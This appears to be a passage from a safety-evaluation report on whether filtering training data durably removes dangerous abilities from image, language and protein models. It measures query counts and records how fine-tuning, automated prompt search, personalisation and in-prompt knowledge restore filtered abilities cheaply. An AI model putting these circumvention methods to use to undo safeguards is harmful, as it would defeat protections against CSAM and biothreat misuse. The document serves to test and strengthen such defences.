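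The 100 pictures also came from only 20 descriptions. If most descriptions never work and a few work reliably, five pictures from one description tell the testers little more than one would. Although all 20 descriptions failed, up to 14% of such descriptions could still work, and an attacker who wrote new ones might succeed after about 20 attempts. Testers with a fixed number of pictures to generate should therefore use as many different descriptions as they can.

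Mistakes in grading limit the result too. If a program wrongly accepts 5% of failed pictures, a model with a perfect filter appears to succeed 5% of the time, which gives a query count of 59. Testers can correct for this if they know how often the program makes each kind of mistake. Let $s$ be the share of true successes that it accepts and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The program then accepts a share $rs + (1-r)f$ of all pictures, and solving for $r$ gives

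$$r = \frac{\text{share accepted} - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose that $s = 0.9$, $f = 0.05$, and the program accepts 6% of the pictures. The corrected success rate is 1.2%, which gives a query count of 254, while the uncorrected rate would give 49. But if $f$ is really 0.04, the count is 128, and if it is 0.06, there may have been no successes. When successes are this rare, the query count depends more on the estimate of $f$ than on the model.

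Having people check every picture the program accepts is safer. In a test with 1,000 pictures and no true successes, they would look at about 50. This removes most of the wrongly accepted pictures but doesn't find the successes the program missed. If the program finds 80% of true successes and people confirm none among 1,000 pictures, the testers have shown only that an attacker needs at least 800 queries.

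Such mistakes matter much less when an attack often succeeds. If the child-filtering study had wrongly counted 5% of failures as successes, the true success rate with handwritten prompts on CC3M would have been about 19% instead of 23%, and an attacker would have needed 15 queries instead of 12.

### Estimating rare successes from small samples

Measuring a low success rate by testing many more pictures quickly becomes impractical. According to *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026), the number of samples needed to see a rare event even once grows in proportion to $1/r$, where $r$ is the event's probability. A usable estimate takes more samples, and *A Machine-Learning-Based Importance Sampling Method to Compute Rare Event Probabilities* (2020) gives the number as proportional to $1/(\varepsilon^2 r)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the testers will accept. Estimating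 a rate of one in a thousand to within about 10% would take roughly 100,000 samples.

Statisticians often use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a rare event. They draw more samples from the situations where the event is likely, then give those samples less weight to correct for the oversampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) adapts the technique to language models and compares it with methods that extrapolate from the model's activations.

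Suppose that one request in 10,000 to an image service belongs to a risky group, that 2% of the pictures in this group show forbidden content, and that no other pictures do. The overall rate is two in a million, so testers who copied ordinary traffic would need about 1.5 million pictures for a 95% chance of seeing one case. If they instead drew half of 1,000 test requests from the risky group, they would expect ten cases. Requests in that group are 5,000 times as common in the test as in real traffic, so each case counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is

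$$\frac{10}{1000 \times 5000} = \text{two in a million}.$$

This figure estimates how often ordinary users will come across forbidden content by accident. It doesn't apply to an attacker, who would send only risky requests, succeed 2% of the time, and so need 149 queries rather than 1.5 million. A developer who reported the reweighted figure as evidence against deliberate misuse would make the model look about 10,000 times as safe as it is.

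Jones and colleagues use a small sample from a large collection of prompts to estimate how well the best prompt in the whole collection will work, which is closer to an attacker's chances. Often, a prompt that seems to fail still has a small chance of working, so they measure this chance, $p$, for every prompt in the sample. Their method assumes that $-\ln p$ for the best prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten best prompts in the sample and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

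For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 works 0.1% of the time, and the best in 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then $-\ln p$ falls by one third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another tenfold increase in prompts should lower it by a third again, to 3.1, so the best prompt in 10,000 should work 4.6% of the time. By the same rule, the best in 100,000 should work about 13% of the time. A tester who tried only 100 prompts might conclude that the attack needs 3,000 queries, but someone who had already found the best of 100,000 prompts could repeat the attack in about 22.

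The researchers tested the method on four language models, using automatically written requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how well the most effective request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would work. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the most effective ones. Forecasts that are too low are the most serious errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

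A tenfold error is tolerable for a developer who wants to know whether a risk is likely to appear once millions of people use a model. It is too large for a precise claim about queries, because if the forecast is 3,000, the true number could be 300 or 30,000. Jones and colleagues also note that the forecast relies on ten prompts, so it can change with the sample, and that the sample may be too small to show how the most effective prompts behave. They assume that attackers draw their prompts from the same source as the testers and don't adapt to the model's responses.

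The method would be harder to apply to image models. A language model assigns a probability to every text it might produce, so testers can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without generating it. An image model provides no comparable probability for "a picture that shows a child", so testers would have to generate many pictures from each prompt and count how many show one. At 100 pictures for each of 900 prompts, that would be 90,000 pictures. Such a test is feasible for dogs in sunglasses but hard to justify for children, even with a harmless proxy.

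### From queries to years

If generating and checking a picture takes five seconds, one machine can run about 126 million queries in 20 years. For an attacker to need that long to reach a 95% chance of success, the success rate would have to be about one in 42 million queries. The table shows how long it takes to reach a 95% chance at different success rates, on one machine and on 100.

| Success rate | $Q_{0.95}$ | One machine | 100 machines |
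|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 12 | 1 minute | 5 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1.7 days | 25 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 173 days | 1.7 days |
| 1 in 42 million | about 126 million | 20 years | 10 weeks |

Even if every generation in the automated search is counted, the total is 1,800, which takes two and a half hours on one machine. By any plausible count, an attacker would need far less than 20 years to get harmful content from the filtered models in the study.

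The right-hand column is more realistic for open-weight models. Each query is independent, so an attacker can split the work across any number of machines without losing efficiency. A barrier that would make an ordinary user give up within minutes may not deter offenders who share computing costs and are willing to wait for days.

Checking the pictures is harder to speed up. An attacker who generated 126 million pictures would need a program to sort them. If the program wrongly accepted 5% of the failures, the attacker would have to look through about 6.3 million pictures, which would take 73 days without a break at one second each. A better program would shorten the search, but when successes are very rare, an attacker may spend more effort recognising one than producing it.

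For a closed-weight model, the provider can also limit the number of queries. If an account may request 100 pictures a day, an attack that needs 12 queries can be finished in one morning, while one that needs 30,000 takes 300 days. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish the longer attack in three days. Creţu and colleagues mention multiple accounts as one reason small barriers may not deter offenders.

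A query count says more about safety if the provider can detect misuse. Suppose that a monitor closes the account on 10% of an attacker's requests, before the service delivers the picture. With a success rate of $r$ per delivered picture, the attacker gets at least one success before losing the account with probability

$$\frac{0.9\,r}{1 - 0.9\,(1 - r)}.$$

Against an unfiltered model with $r = 0.9$, one account succeeds 89% of the time. A filter that lowers $r$ to 0.23 reduces this to 67%, and the attacker needs three accounts for a 95% chance of success. If the filter lowered $r$ to 0.002, one account would succeed less than 2% of the time, and the attacker would need 168 accounts. Together, the filter and the monitor would be a serious obstacle. Without the monitor, the attacker would need only about 1,500 queries for the same chance, or two hours on one machine. These figures are invented,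 and Creţu and colleagues tested the filter alone, but they call for research on how filtering works in combination with other defences.

The calculation so far follows one attacker, but a developer also has to consider everyone who uses the model. Jones and colleagues observe that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models answer billions a day. At the success rate that gives one attacker a 20-year wait, 10,000 people making 1,000 attempts each would have a 21% chance of at least one success.

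### Why a low count is stronger evidence than a high one

A low query count is enough to refute the claim that the content is hard to obtain from that model, because a better attack can only lower the count. Small errors in the success rate don't change that conclusion.

Even when the estimated number of queries is high, the testers' own list may contain a prompt that works reliably. Suppose they write 900 prompts for a dog wearing sunglasses, and one works every time while the others never do. An attacker who draws prompts at random succeeds on average once in 900 attempts and needs 2,695 queries for a 95% chance of at least one success, but an attacker who knows the right prompt needs only one query. Testers who generated a single picture from each prompt would see one success in 900 and might dismiss the most important result of the test as a fluke. They should repeat every prompt that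 succeeds even once before they calculate an average.

Testers also cannot make up for a weak attack by running it for longer. To support a claim that an attack would take 20 years, using trials alone, they would need about 126 million failures in a row, which would take the same 20 years of machine time. A thousand machines could finish in about a week, but the result would still cover only the prompts and noise that the testers drew. Creţu and colleagues therefore treat the query count as enough to show that a defence is inadequate, but doubt that it can show that one is adequate. They call for research on which attacks to test first and on how to measure the share of possible attacks that a test has covered.

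Until such measures exist, testers can make a high count more informative by showing how it changed as they improved the attack. If ten times as much effort on finding prompts lowers the count from 5,000 to 4,800, further effort with the same methods will probably not lower it much. If it lowers the count from 5,000 to 600, the testers should expect a determined attacker to get well below 600.

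## Measuring how much further training undoes the filter

A query count measures a model as its developer released it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further before sending the first query, so a developer who publishes the weights also has to know how much training would restore the removed ability. In the time condition from the security game, $t_1$ is the time needed to adapt the model in this way.

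### What testers should record

Testers should record how much data, how many training steps (updates of the model's weights) and how much computation an attack used, because an attacker may find one of these easy and another hard. For example, an expert may need months to assemble useful text on an obscure subject, even if training on it takes an afternoon.

Testers usually count the ability as restored once the fine-tuned filtered model does as well as the matched unfiltered one. Because they test only at intervals, they can place the amount of training needed only between the last test the model failed and the first it passed. If an attack ends before the filtered model catches up, it shows only that restoring the ability takes more training than the attack used.

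Fine-tuning can improve the unfiltered model too, which complicates the comparison. Maiwald and colleagues took a protein model trained on data without viral proteins and fine-tuned it on laboratory results for nonviral proteins only. Its average correlation with measured mutation effects on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so fine-tuning both models narrowed the gap between them by only about a fifth. A developer can use the first figure to judge whether an attacker can get what the original unfiltered model would have offered, and the second to judge whether the filter still puts the attacker at a disadvantage. Testers can report both figures if they fine-tune the matched unfiltered model as well as the filtered one.

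Expressing the further training needed to undo a filter as a share of the original training also helps. Creţu and colleagues want adaptation to take about as much work as training from scratch, a share near 100%. None of the filters below comes close.

### Fine-tuning and personalising image models

Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned each filtered model on 1,000 images of children, which took 16 minutes on one GPU. The LAION-Face model then needed the same number of queries as the unfiltered one to produce a child wearing glasses, and the CC3M model needed one more query.

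When most attempts succeed, the query count is an imprecise measure, because one extra query could reflect a large drop in the success rate or almost none. The raters' confidence is a more sensitive measure. Fine-tuning restored about 62% of the confidence lost to filtering on CC3M and 80% on LAION-Face, leaving confidence 0.90 and 0.42 points below the unfiltered models.

The people in the successful pictures also still looked older than those from the unfiltered models, by 2.6 years on CC3M and 3.3 years on LAION-Face, compared with over seven years on both before fine-tuning. The filter's remaining effect was therefore measurable but would hardly slow an attacker down. The researchers did not fine-tune the unfiltered models on the same images, so part of the improvement may come from extra training in general and not from relearning what a child looks like.

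Filtering had no detectable effect on personalisation. The researchers chose three child actors who became famous after the training datasets were assembled, and first checked that the models could not draw them by name. They then personalised both the filtered and the unfiltered models on a handful of photographs of each child and asked for a picture of that child wearing glasses. Five internal raters judged how confident they were that each picture showed a child in glasses and that it showed the right child. Neither confidence rating was statistically significantly lower for the filtered models.

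The test used ten pictures per child and model, so it could have missed a small effect. On CC3M, the 95% range for the change in confidence runs from a drop of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.1. Even a drop of 0.8 would be only a third of the effect that filtering had on ordinary prompts. The result makes sense because filtering out children removes information about what children in general look like, and the photographs used for personalisation show the model what one specific child looks like.

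### A filter that misses nothing

The filters in these tests had left thousands of images of children in the data. The Sprigatito experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 tested whether a better detector would make fine-tuning harder. No part of the model had been trained on images of Sprigatito, a Pokémon character, and this included the ready-made parts that the child-filtering experiments had reused.

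Prompts alone had failed, but after Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 out of 100 attempts. With a scrambled name, it succeeded 85 times. Chance could easily account for that difference, so the hint in the real name did not explain the result.

Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on billions of images, so the result doesn't depend on the small scale of the researchers' own models. But the test used only one character, and only one author judged the results. A cartoon character always looks much the same, whereas children vary, so 200 pictures of one character may teach a model more than 200 pictures of different children. Stable Diffusion also had the advantage of having already learned a lot about cats and cartoons, but a model trained on data without children would have a similar advantage, because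 it would still have learned about adults.

A developer of an open-weight image model therefore can't expect better detection to solve the problem. Perfect recall might greatly increase the query count for the released model but still leave $t_1$ at a few minutes.

### Language models that withstood fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues got a much better result with biology. They fine-tuned their filtered language models on the WMDP project's documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted this attack throughout, and that it was longer than any in the ten or so comparable studies they reviewed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had failed more than ten times sooner.

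Harmless fine-tuning can also undo some safeguards, which matters because companies routinely adapt open models to their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change, but the same text quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when the text it is processing involves a harmful subject. This difference fits the idea behind filtering, which is that unrelated training can't uncover knowledge a model never learned.

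The result is stronger if the model still had not recovered its lost performance when the attack ended. O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as a level their models withstood, which would make it a minimum for undoing the filter. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same number of steps as enough to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Even if each run took that long, it would cost only about $170 at the same hourly rate.

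O'Brien and colleagues concede that the budget is small in absolute terms. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run several thousand more for little extra money, though finding good data may be harder.

They also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the WMDP documents with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. The models became slightly slower to learn the real material during an attack, but their scores on the biology questions often went up. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

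### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply the filtered knowledge in the prompt instead of training it back into the weights. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory, and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then gave each model the questions with and without the abstracts.

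The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this because it makes a model worse at handling the subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, but an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract got past every combination tested.

How serious this is depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that only repeats what a search tool finds adds little, since the attacker could have read the same page. Their test is close to that case, because each abstract contains the answer. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine a dozen papers into a plan that none of them contains, which would be more useful to an attacker and require more understanding of the subject.

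The same property could be an advantage in a closed-weight service. A provider could filter a subject out of the model, store information about it in a separate database, and give the model access to that database only when it is serving approved biologists.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford use a different measure, compute slowdown, which needs no attack at all. They train a series of unfiltered models with increasing amounts of compute and plot how well each predicts text on the filtered subject. Then they take a filtered model, find the point on the curve where an unfiltered model does equally well, and compare the two amounts of compute. If the filtered model used $C_f$ and the unfiltered model would need $C_u$, then

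$$\text{compute slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_u}.$$

Suppose that unfiltered models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have prediction errors of 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 on text about cricket. A model trained with 100 units on data with cricket filtered out has an error of 3.5. An unfiltered model reaches the same error with 10 units, so the slowdown is 100/10, or 10.

For models with 1.8 billion weights, removing whole medical documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing individual medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute rises with roughly the square of model size. By that rule, the document-filtered model did as well on medical text as an unfiltered model with about 330 million weights, and the token-filtered model did as well as one with about 21 million.

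The smallest model in the series had 61 million weights, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve beyond the models the researchers trained. This makes it less certain than the figure of 30. The effect is almost certainly large, though, since the token-filtered model also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

The 7,000-fold slowdown compares two ways of training from scratch. An attacker starts with a finished model that has already learned grammar, chemistry and how articles are written, so would not need 7,000 times as much compute to restore it. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning attacks, restoring the token-filtered model took about 13 times as many tokens as restoring a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. Restoring the document-filtered model took about 1.5 times as many. By this measure, token filtering was about nine times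 as resistant as document filtering, although their slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200. A developer of an open-weight model should quote the fine-tuning result.

### Recovery with a novel's worth of text

Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar attack on smaller models, and their results suggest that document filtering is very weak. They fine-tuned each model on research articles from PubMed, a biomedical database, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took for a document filter, a token filter and their own method, DETER, which also trains the model against medical text.

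| Weights in the model | Document filter | Token filter | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest size, undoing DETER took 20 times as many tokens as undoing the document filter. The researchers changed the strength of DETER and of the token filter for that size, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

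The first column is the most surprising, because 100,000 tokens is about the length of one novel, which is presumably too little text to teach the model medicine. The model probably learned the phrasing and vocabulary of PubMed articles, and this lowered its prediction error enough to match an unfiltered model trained on fewer such articles. Fine-tuning the unfiltered model on the same text would show how much of the recovery came from learning style.

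The results on medical questions support this reading. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models well past the point where those trained with DETER had caught up in predicting PubMed text. Even at the end, the DETER models did worse on the questions than the models with only a document filter. Testers who want to know whether an attacker regains useful knowledge therefore need to ask questions as well as measure prediction error.

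### Recovery costs in biological models

Wei and colleagues built BioRiskEval, a set of tests, to see whether fine-tuning could restore what Evo 2's developers had filtered out. Besides the mutation and influenza tests, BioRiskEval has one that measures how well the model predicts the genomes of viruses that infect humans, using more than ten million sequences.

In two case studies, researchers fine-tuned the model on all but one species in a genus (a group of closely related species). Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 GPU-hours, the model predicted the held-out species' genome about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a type in its original training data. A filter that removed single species but left their relatives in the data would therefore offer almost no resistance.

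Transfer across larger evolutionary distances was much weaker. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus and fine-tuned on others from the same family, 1,000 steps improved prediction by about 20% in one case, though it was still worse than for harmless DNA, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in the other. Fine-tuning on a broader collection of viruses for 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 GPU-hours, raised the average correlation with measured mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of the unfiltered protein model ESM 2.

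Evo 2 has no unfiltered counterpart, so nobody can tell how much of the lost ability has returned. Maiwald and colleagues could measure this because they had an unfiltered model to compare with each filtered one. They fine-tuned their filtered protein models on the viral proteins they had removed, tested them every 500 steps for most model sizes, and noted when each matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the compute needed in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations) for models initially trained without viral proteins or their close relatives.

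| Weights in the model | To recover prediction of viral proteins | To recover prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

The most expensive recovery, on a model with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 GPU-hours and cost between $47 and $79. The model's original training took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, so the attacker used at most 0.4% as much compute as the developer.

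The compute needed to undo the filter also varied with the viruses tested. At 650 million weights, predictions for some groups of viruses recovered with less than 0.6 exaFLOPs of further training, while others needed more than 4. A developer who reports a single figure should say which viruses it covers. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the improvement on viral ones.

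The attacks assume the attacker can get the removed data, which is realistic for proteins because most sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data or to the models themselves. Their results give some reason to think data controls would work. When they filtered out only some viral families, the models mostly lost the ability to predict those families and did not make up for it with what they had learned from other families.

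### Why filtering seems to fail for images and hold for text

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight image models "no protection", while O'Brien and colleagues call their language models' resistance the best so far. The table compares the main attacks. In the last column, the entries for image models compare GPU time on different kinds of GPU, so they are only rough. The other entries compare tokens.

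| Filtered model | Size of the attack | Result | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, no children (Creţu and colleagues) | 1,000 images | Within one query of the unfiltered model | about 0.06% |
| Text, no biothreat material (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens | Reported as still resisting | about 0.06% |
| Text, no medicine, 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) | 100,000 tokens | Matched on PubMed text | about 0.0005% |
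| Proteins, no viruses, 3 billion weights (Maiwald and colleagues) | about 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | Matched on viral proteins | about 0.25% to 0.4% |

The size of the attack doesn't explain why the image models lost the filter's effect more easily than O'Brien and colleagues' language models. The attack on the image models was about as large relative to the original training, and much smaller in absolute terms.

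Data that the detector missed is a more plausible cause. A model that has already learned a little about what children look like may need only a little more training. The LAION-Face model recovered more fully, although Creţu and colleagues attribute this to it being a better model overall. But the Sprigatito experiment had no leftover examples, and 200 pictures were still enough. Further training also undid the protein filter, even though that filter had removed close relatives of viral proteins. Leftover data may therefore speed up an attack, but it isn't necessary for the attack to succeed.

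The subject probably matters more. A few hundred photographs of dogs contain nearly everything a model needs to draw another dog, but a few hundred pages about cricket history won't teach it about the matches they leave out, however well it learns them. Questions about biology are more like cricket history, because each may depend on a separate fact. Evo 2's results are consistent with this, since fine-tuning carried over to close relatives of the viruses in the new data but hardly at all to more distant ones.

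If so, some of the resistance in text comes from the attacker's lack of data rather than the model's weights. A test with a harmless subject could distinguish these explanations. Suppose developers filter cricket from a language model's training data, and testers then fine-tune the model on the history of half the world's cricket teams and ask it about both halves. If the model soon answers questions about the first half but still can't answer questions about the second, an attacker with complete data would succeed quickly. If it does poorly on both, the filter has made the subject harder to learn.

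The choice of measure also explains much of the difference between results. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was undone by one three-thousandth as much text as O'Brien and colleagues' models reportedly withstood. The models and subjects differ, but so do the tests, and a model regains the ability to predict text in a familiar style much more easily than the ability to answer hundreds of questions. Creţu and colleagues' image study also used a lenient test, because an attacker needs only one acceptable picture. If they had required the fine-tuned models to match the unfiltered ones in every respect, as Maiwald and colleagues did for average performance, they would have had to report incomplete recovery, since the raters were still less confident and the children still looked about three years older.

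The researchers also judge success by different standards. The protein models withstood more tokens of fine-tuning than O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, although protein and English tokens aren't directly comparable. Maiwald and colleagues nevertheless call filtering "not durable", because anyone with $80 and public data can undo it. O'Brien and colleagues call resistance to less fine-tuning state of the art, because earlier safeguards failed much sooner. Both descriptions are fair, and neither suggests that filtering alone would stop an attacker with good data and a modest budget.

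### Whether larger models are easier to restore

Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to protect less as datasets grow, because attackers needed fewer queries on LAION-Face than on CC3M, which is one-fifteenth the size. But the filter also had lower recall on LAION-Face, and every image there contains a face, so size may not be the reason.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where slowdowns grew with scale. They enlarged the dataset along with the model, so their larger models also saw more of the medical text the filter had missed. Leftover data therefore doesn't always weaken a filter's effect as training grows.

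The two positions are easier to reconcile once absolute and relative performance are separated. Suppose that prediction error on the filtered subject falls with compute $C$ as $A\,C^{-a}$ for unfiltered models and more slowly, as $B\,C^{-b}$ with $b < a$, for filtered ones. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$\text{compute slowdown} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,1-b/a}.$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.04$, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the slowdown by 2.5 and lowers the filtered model's error by 17%. The filtered model becomes more capable even as it falls further behind the unfiltered one. The slowdown measures what the filter achieved, but an attacker cares only about what the filtered model can do.

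The measure for images of children also has a ceiling that the measure for medical text lacks. The unfiltered image models already succeeded in most attempts and had little room to improve, so any progress by a filtered model narrows the gap. As models grow, filtering could therefore keep becoming more effective for medical text while becoming less effective for images of children.

The researchers also disagree about whether larger models need more fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to undo the filter. Rathi and Radford found that they needed less, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Much of this disagreement comes from how each team scaled its training. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, so the share could fall even if the attacker needed the same number of tokens. Glarou and Jaggi scaled their training similarly and also found that the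 share fell, from about 0.017% at the smallest size to 0.010% at the largest, even though undoing DETER took five times as many tokens at the largest size.

Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same number of tokens, so any increase in the attacker's data also raises its share of the training data. Larger models needed more data to recover, though the team had expected them to need less. They improved faster per step, but filtering had also left them further behind, and the second effect was stronger. Converted into tokens, recovery took roughly 260 to 390 million at 150 million weights, 0.9 to 1.05 billion at 650 million, and 0.8 to 1.3 billion at 3 billion. The trend is clearest up to 650 million weights, since the last two ranges overlap. The team also trained only one model of each kind.

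An attacker ultimately pays the absolute cost, which for proteins clearly rose with model size, mostly because each token takes more computing in a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If their trend across models of 150 million to 3 billion weights continued, the cost for a model a hundred times larger than their largest would be very roughly $10,000 to $70,000. That would stop a curious individual but not a well-funded group, where only one member would have to pay before sharing the result.

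Nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion weights, larger than any of the language models in these studies.

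## What the results allow a developer to claim

These tests give a developer a recall figure, several success rates and a record of how quickly fine-tuning undid the filter's effect. Each number applies to only one model and one method of attack, but most people will read only a sentence such as "we filter our training data to prevent misuse". Creţu and colleagues found no agreed definition of data filtering in policy documents or academic papers, even though earlier writers had called it the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted abilities. The claim itself therefore has to explain what the filter removed and what the tests covered.

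### Three versions of one claim

Suppose a company runs an image service on a closed-weight model and doesn't offer fine-tuning. It removed dogs from the training data to prevent pictures of a dog in a dinosaur costume, which the testers again pretend are illegal. The testers use a dog wearing sunglasses as their proxy, and count a picture as a success if at least three of five raters are at least slightly confident that it shows a dog wearing sunglasses. All the figures in this example are invented.

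| Attack | Success rate, unfiltered model | Success rate, filtered model | Queries for a 95% chance, unfiltered | Queries for a 95% chance, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 handwritten prompts, one picture each | 80% | 2% | 2 | 149 |
| 400 automated searches, one new picture from each prompt found | 95% | 5% | 1 | 59 |
| Handwritten prompts after 30 minutes of fine-tuning on one GPU | 82% | 78% | 2 | 2 |

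The company cannot claim that its model is unable to generate dogs, because the filtered model produced a dog in sunglasses in 20 of the first 1,000 attempts. Even if all 1,000 attempts had failed, the test would only have put an upper limit on the success rate.

A more careful employee's suggestion, "Filtering makes it 40 times harder to generate dogs," is ambiguous because "harder" could refer to any of several results. With handwritten prompts, the success rate fell by a factor of 40, from 80% to 2%, but the number of queries rose about 75-fold. With the automated search, the success rate fell by a factor of 19 and the number of queries rose 59-fold. After fine-tuning, filtering made hardly any difference. Readers also can't tell from the claim whether getting a dog takes minutes or years.

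The evidence supports a longer statement:

> Our image service uses a closed-weight model and offers no fine-tuning. Before training the part of the model that draws, we removed every picture that our detector flagged as showing a dog. We estimate that 480,000 pictures of dogs remained. We could not test the content we want to prevent, so we tested pictures of a dog wearing sunglasses. We used handwritten prompts and an automated search that generated 200 pictures for each prompt it found. The prompts from the search worked better. With them, an attacker must generate about 59 more pictures (95% range 38 to 91) to have a 95% chance of getting one that most raters accept. With a matched model trained on unfiltered data, the attacker needs to generate only one. Anyone who obtained the weights could undo the filter in half an hour on one GPU. We have not tested other attacks.

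For a press release, the company could shorten this to "In our tests, filtering raised the number of attempts needed from 1 to about 59, but it would not protect the model if the weights leaked", and link to the full version. It should keep the clause about leaked weights, because a reader who saw only the first half would overestimate the protection.

The range of 38 to 91 covers only chance variation in the pictures. It doesn't account for differences between training runs, the possibility that other raters would be stricter, or the difference between sunglasses and a dinosaur costume. The company should state these limits in the full report, because readers often assume a 95% range covers every source of error.

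A claim should also specify whether it describes the model or the whole service. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes an argument that a system lacks an ability from a "control" argument that the system can't do something with the existing safeguards in place. If the company also blocks requests for dogs, and testers get no dogs through its website, that result supports a control argument but doesn't show that the filter kept the model from learning about dogs. The result would no longer apply if the company published the weights, because people who downloaded them could run the model without the blocking program.

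### How small changes to a test can overturn a claim

Even a carefully worded claim can fail if the test behind it was fragile. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) describe TAR, which further trains a language model to suppress its knowledge of weapons and make that knowledge hard to restore. They write in the abstract that "adversaries cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". They were more cautious in the conclusion of the 2024 version, where they called the method robust under the testing "that we consider".

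Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original fine-tuning attacks with the original code, five times each with different random seeds. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks left the model scoring at about chance on WMDP's biology questions, and that the third raised its score to about 45%. In the reruns, the highest score for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's score before it had the safeguard. The more cautious wording was therefore also too strong, because these attacks were part of the original evaluation.

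An attacker can rerun a failed attack. If an attack works in one run out of three, a tester who runs it once has a 67% chance of missing the problem. Five runs reduce that chance to 13%. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result for the defence across the runs, not the average.

Other minor choices also affected the results. An earlier version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format but, without any fine-tuning, over 45% when the questions were formatted as a chat and the model's full answers were read. With RepNoise, another safeguard meant to remove harmful information, training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. In the original evaluation of RepNoise, about three-quarters of the test examples also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

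TAR and RepNoise modify a finished model, so their failures don't show that filtering is weak. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the scores of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built, whereas TAR and RepNoise failed this test. But a developer who tests a filter with one run of each attack, one question format and custom training software could make the same testing mistakes. Qi and colleagues recommend widely used software because attacks succeeded more consistently with a standard training program than with the original custom code.

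### Choosing the attackers

How a model is released determines which attackers a test has to include. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers people who write prompts, people who change the weights, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers and alter its internal activity as it works. This last method takes far fewer resources than training, and a developer who tested an open-weight model only with prompts and fine-tuning would miss it.

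Within those limits, testers can justify their choices with evidence about what offenders do. Creţu and colleagues used a Stable Diffusion design, fine-tuning and personalisation because people who make AI-generated CSAM favour all three. The researchers also mention web services that personalise a model in one click, so testers shouldn't exclude an attack just because it once required technical skill. But evidence about past offenders can't reveal attacks that nobody has needed yet, so testers should also add attacks designed for the particular filter. For instance, if a detector mostly missed dogs photographed from a distance, testers should prompt the model for distant dogs.

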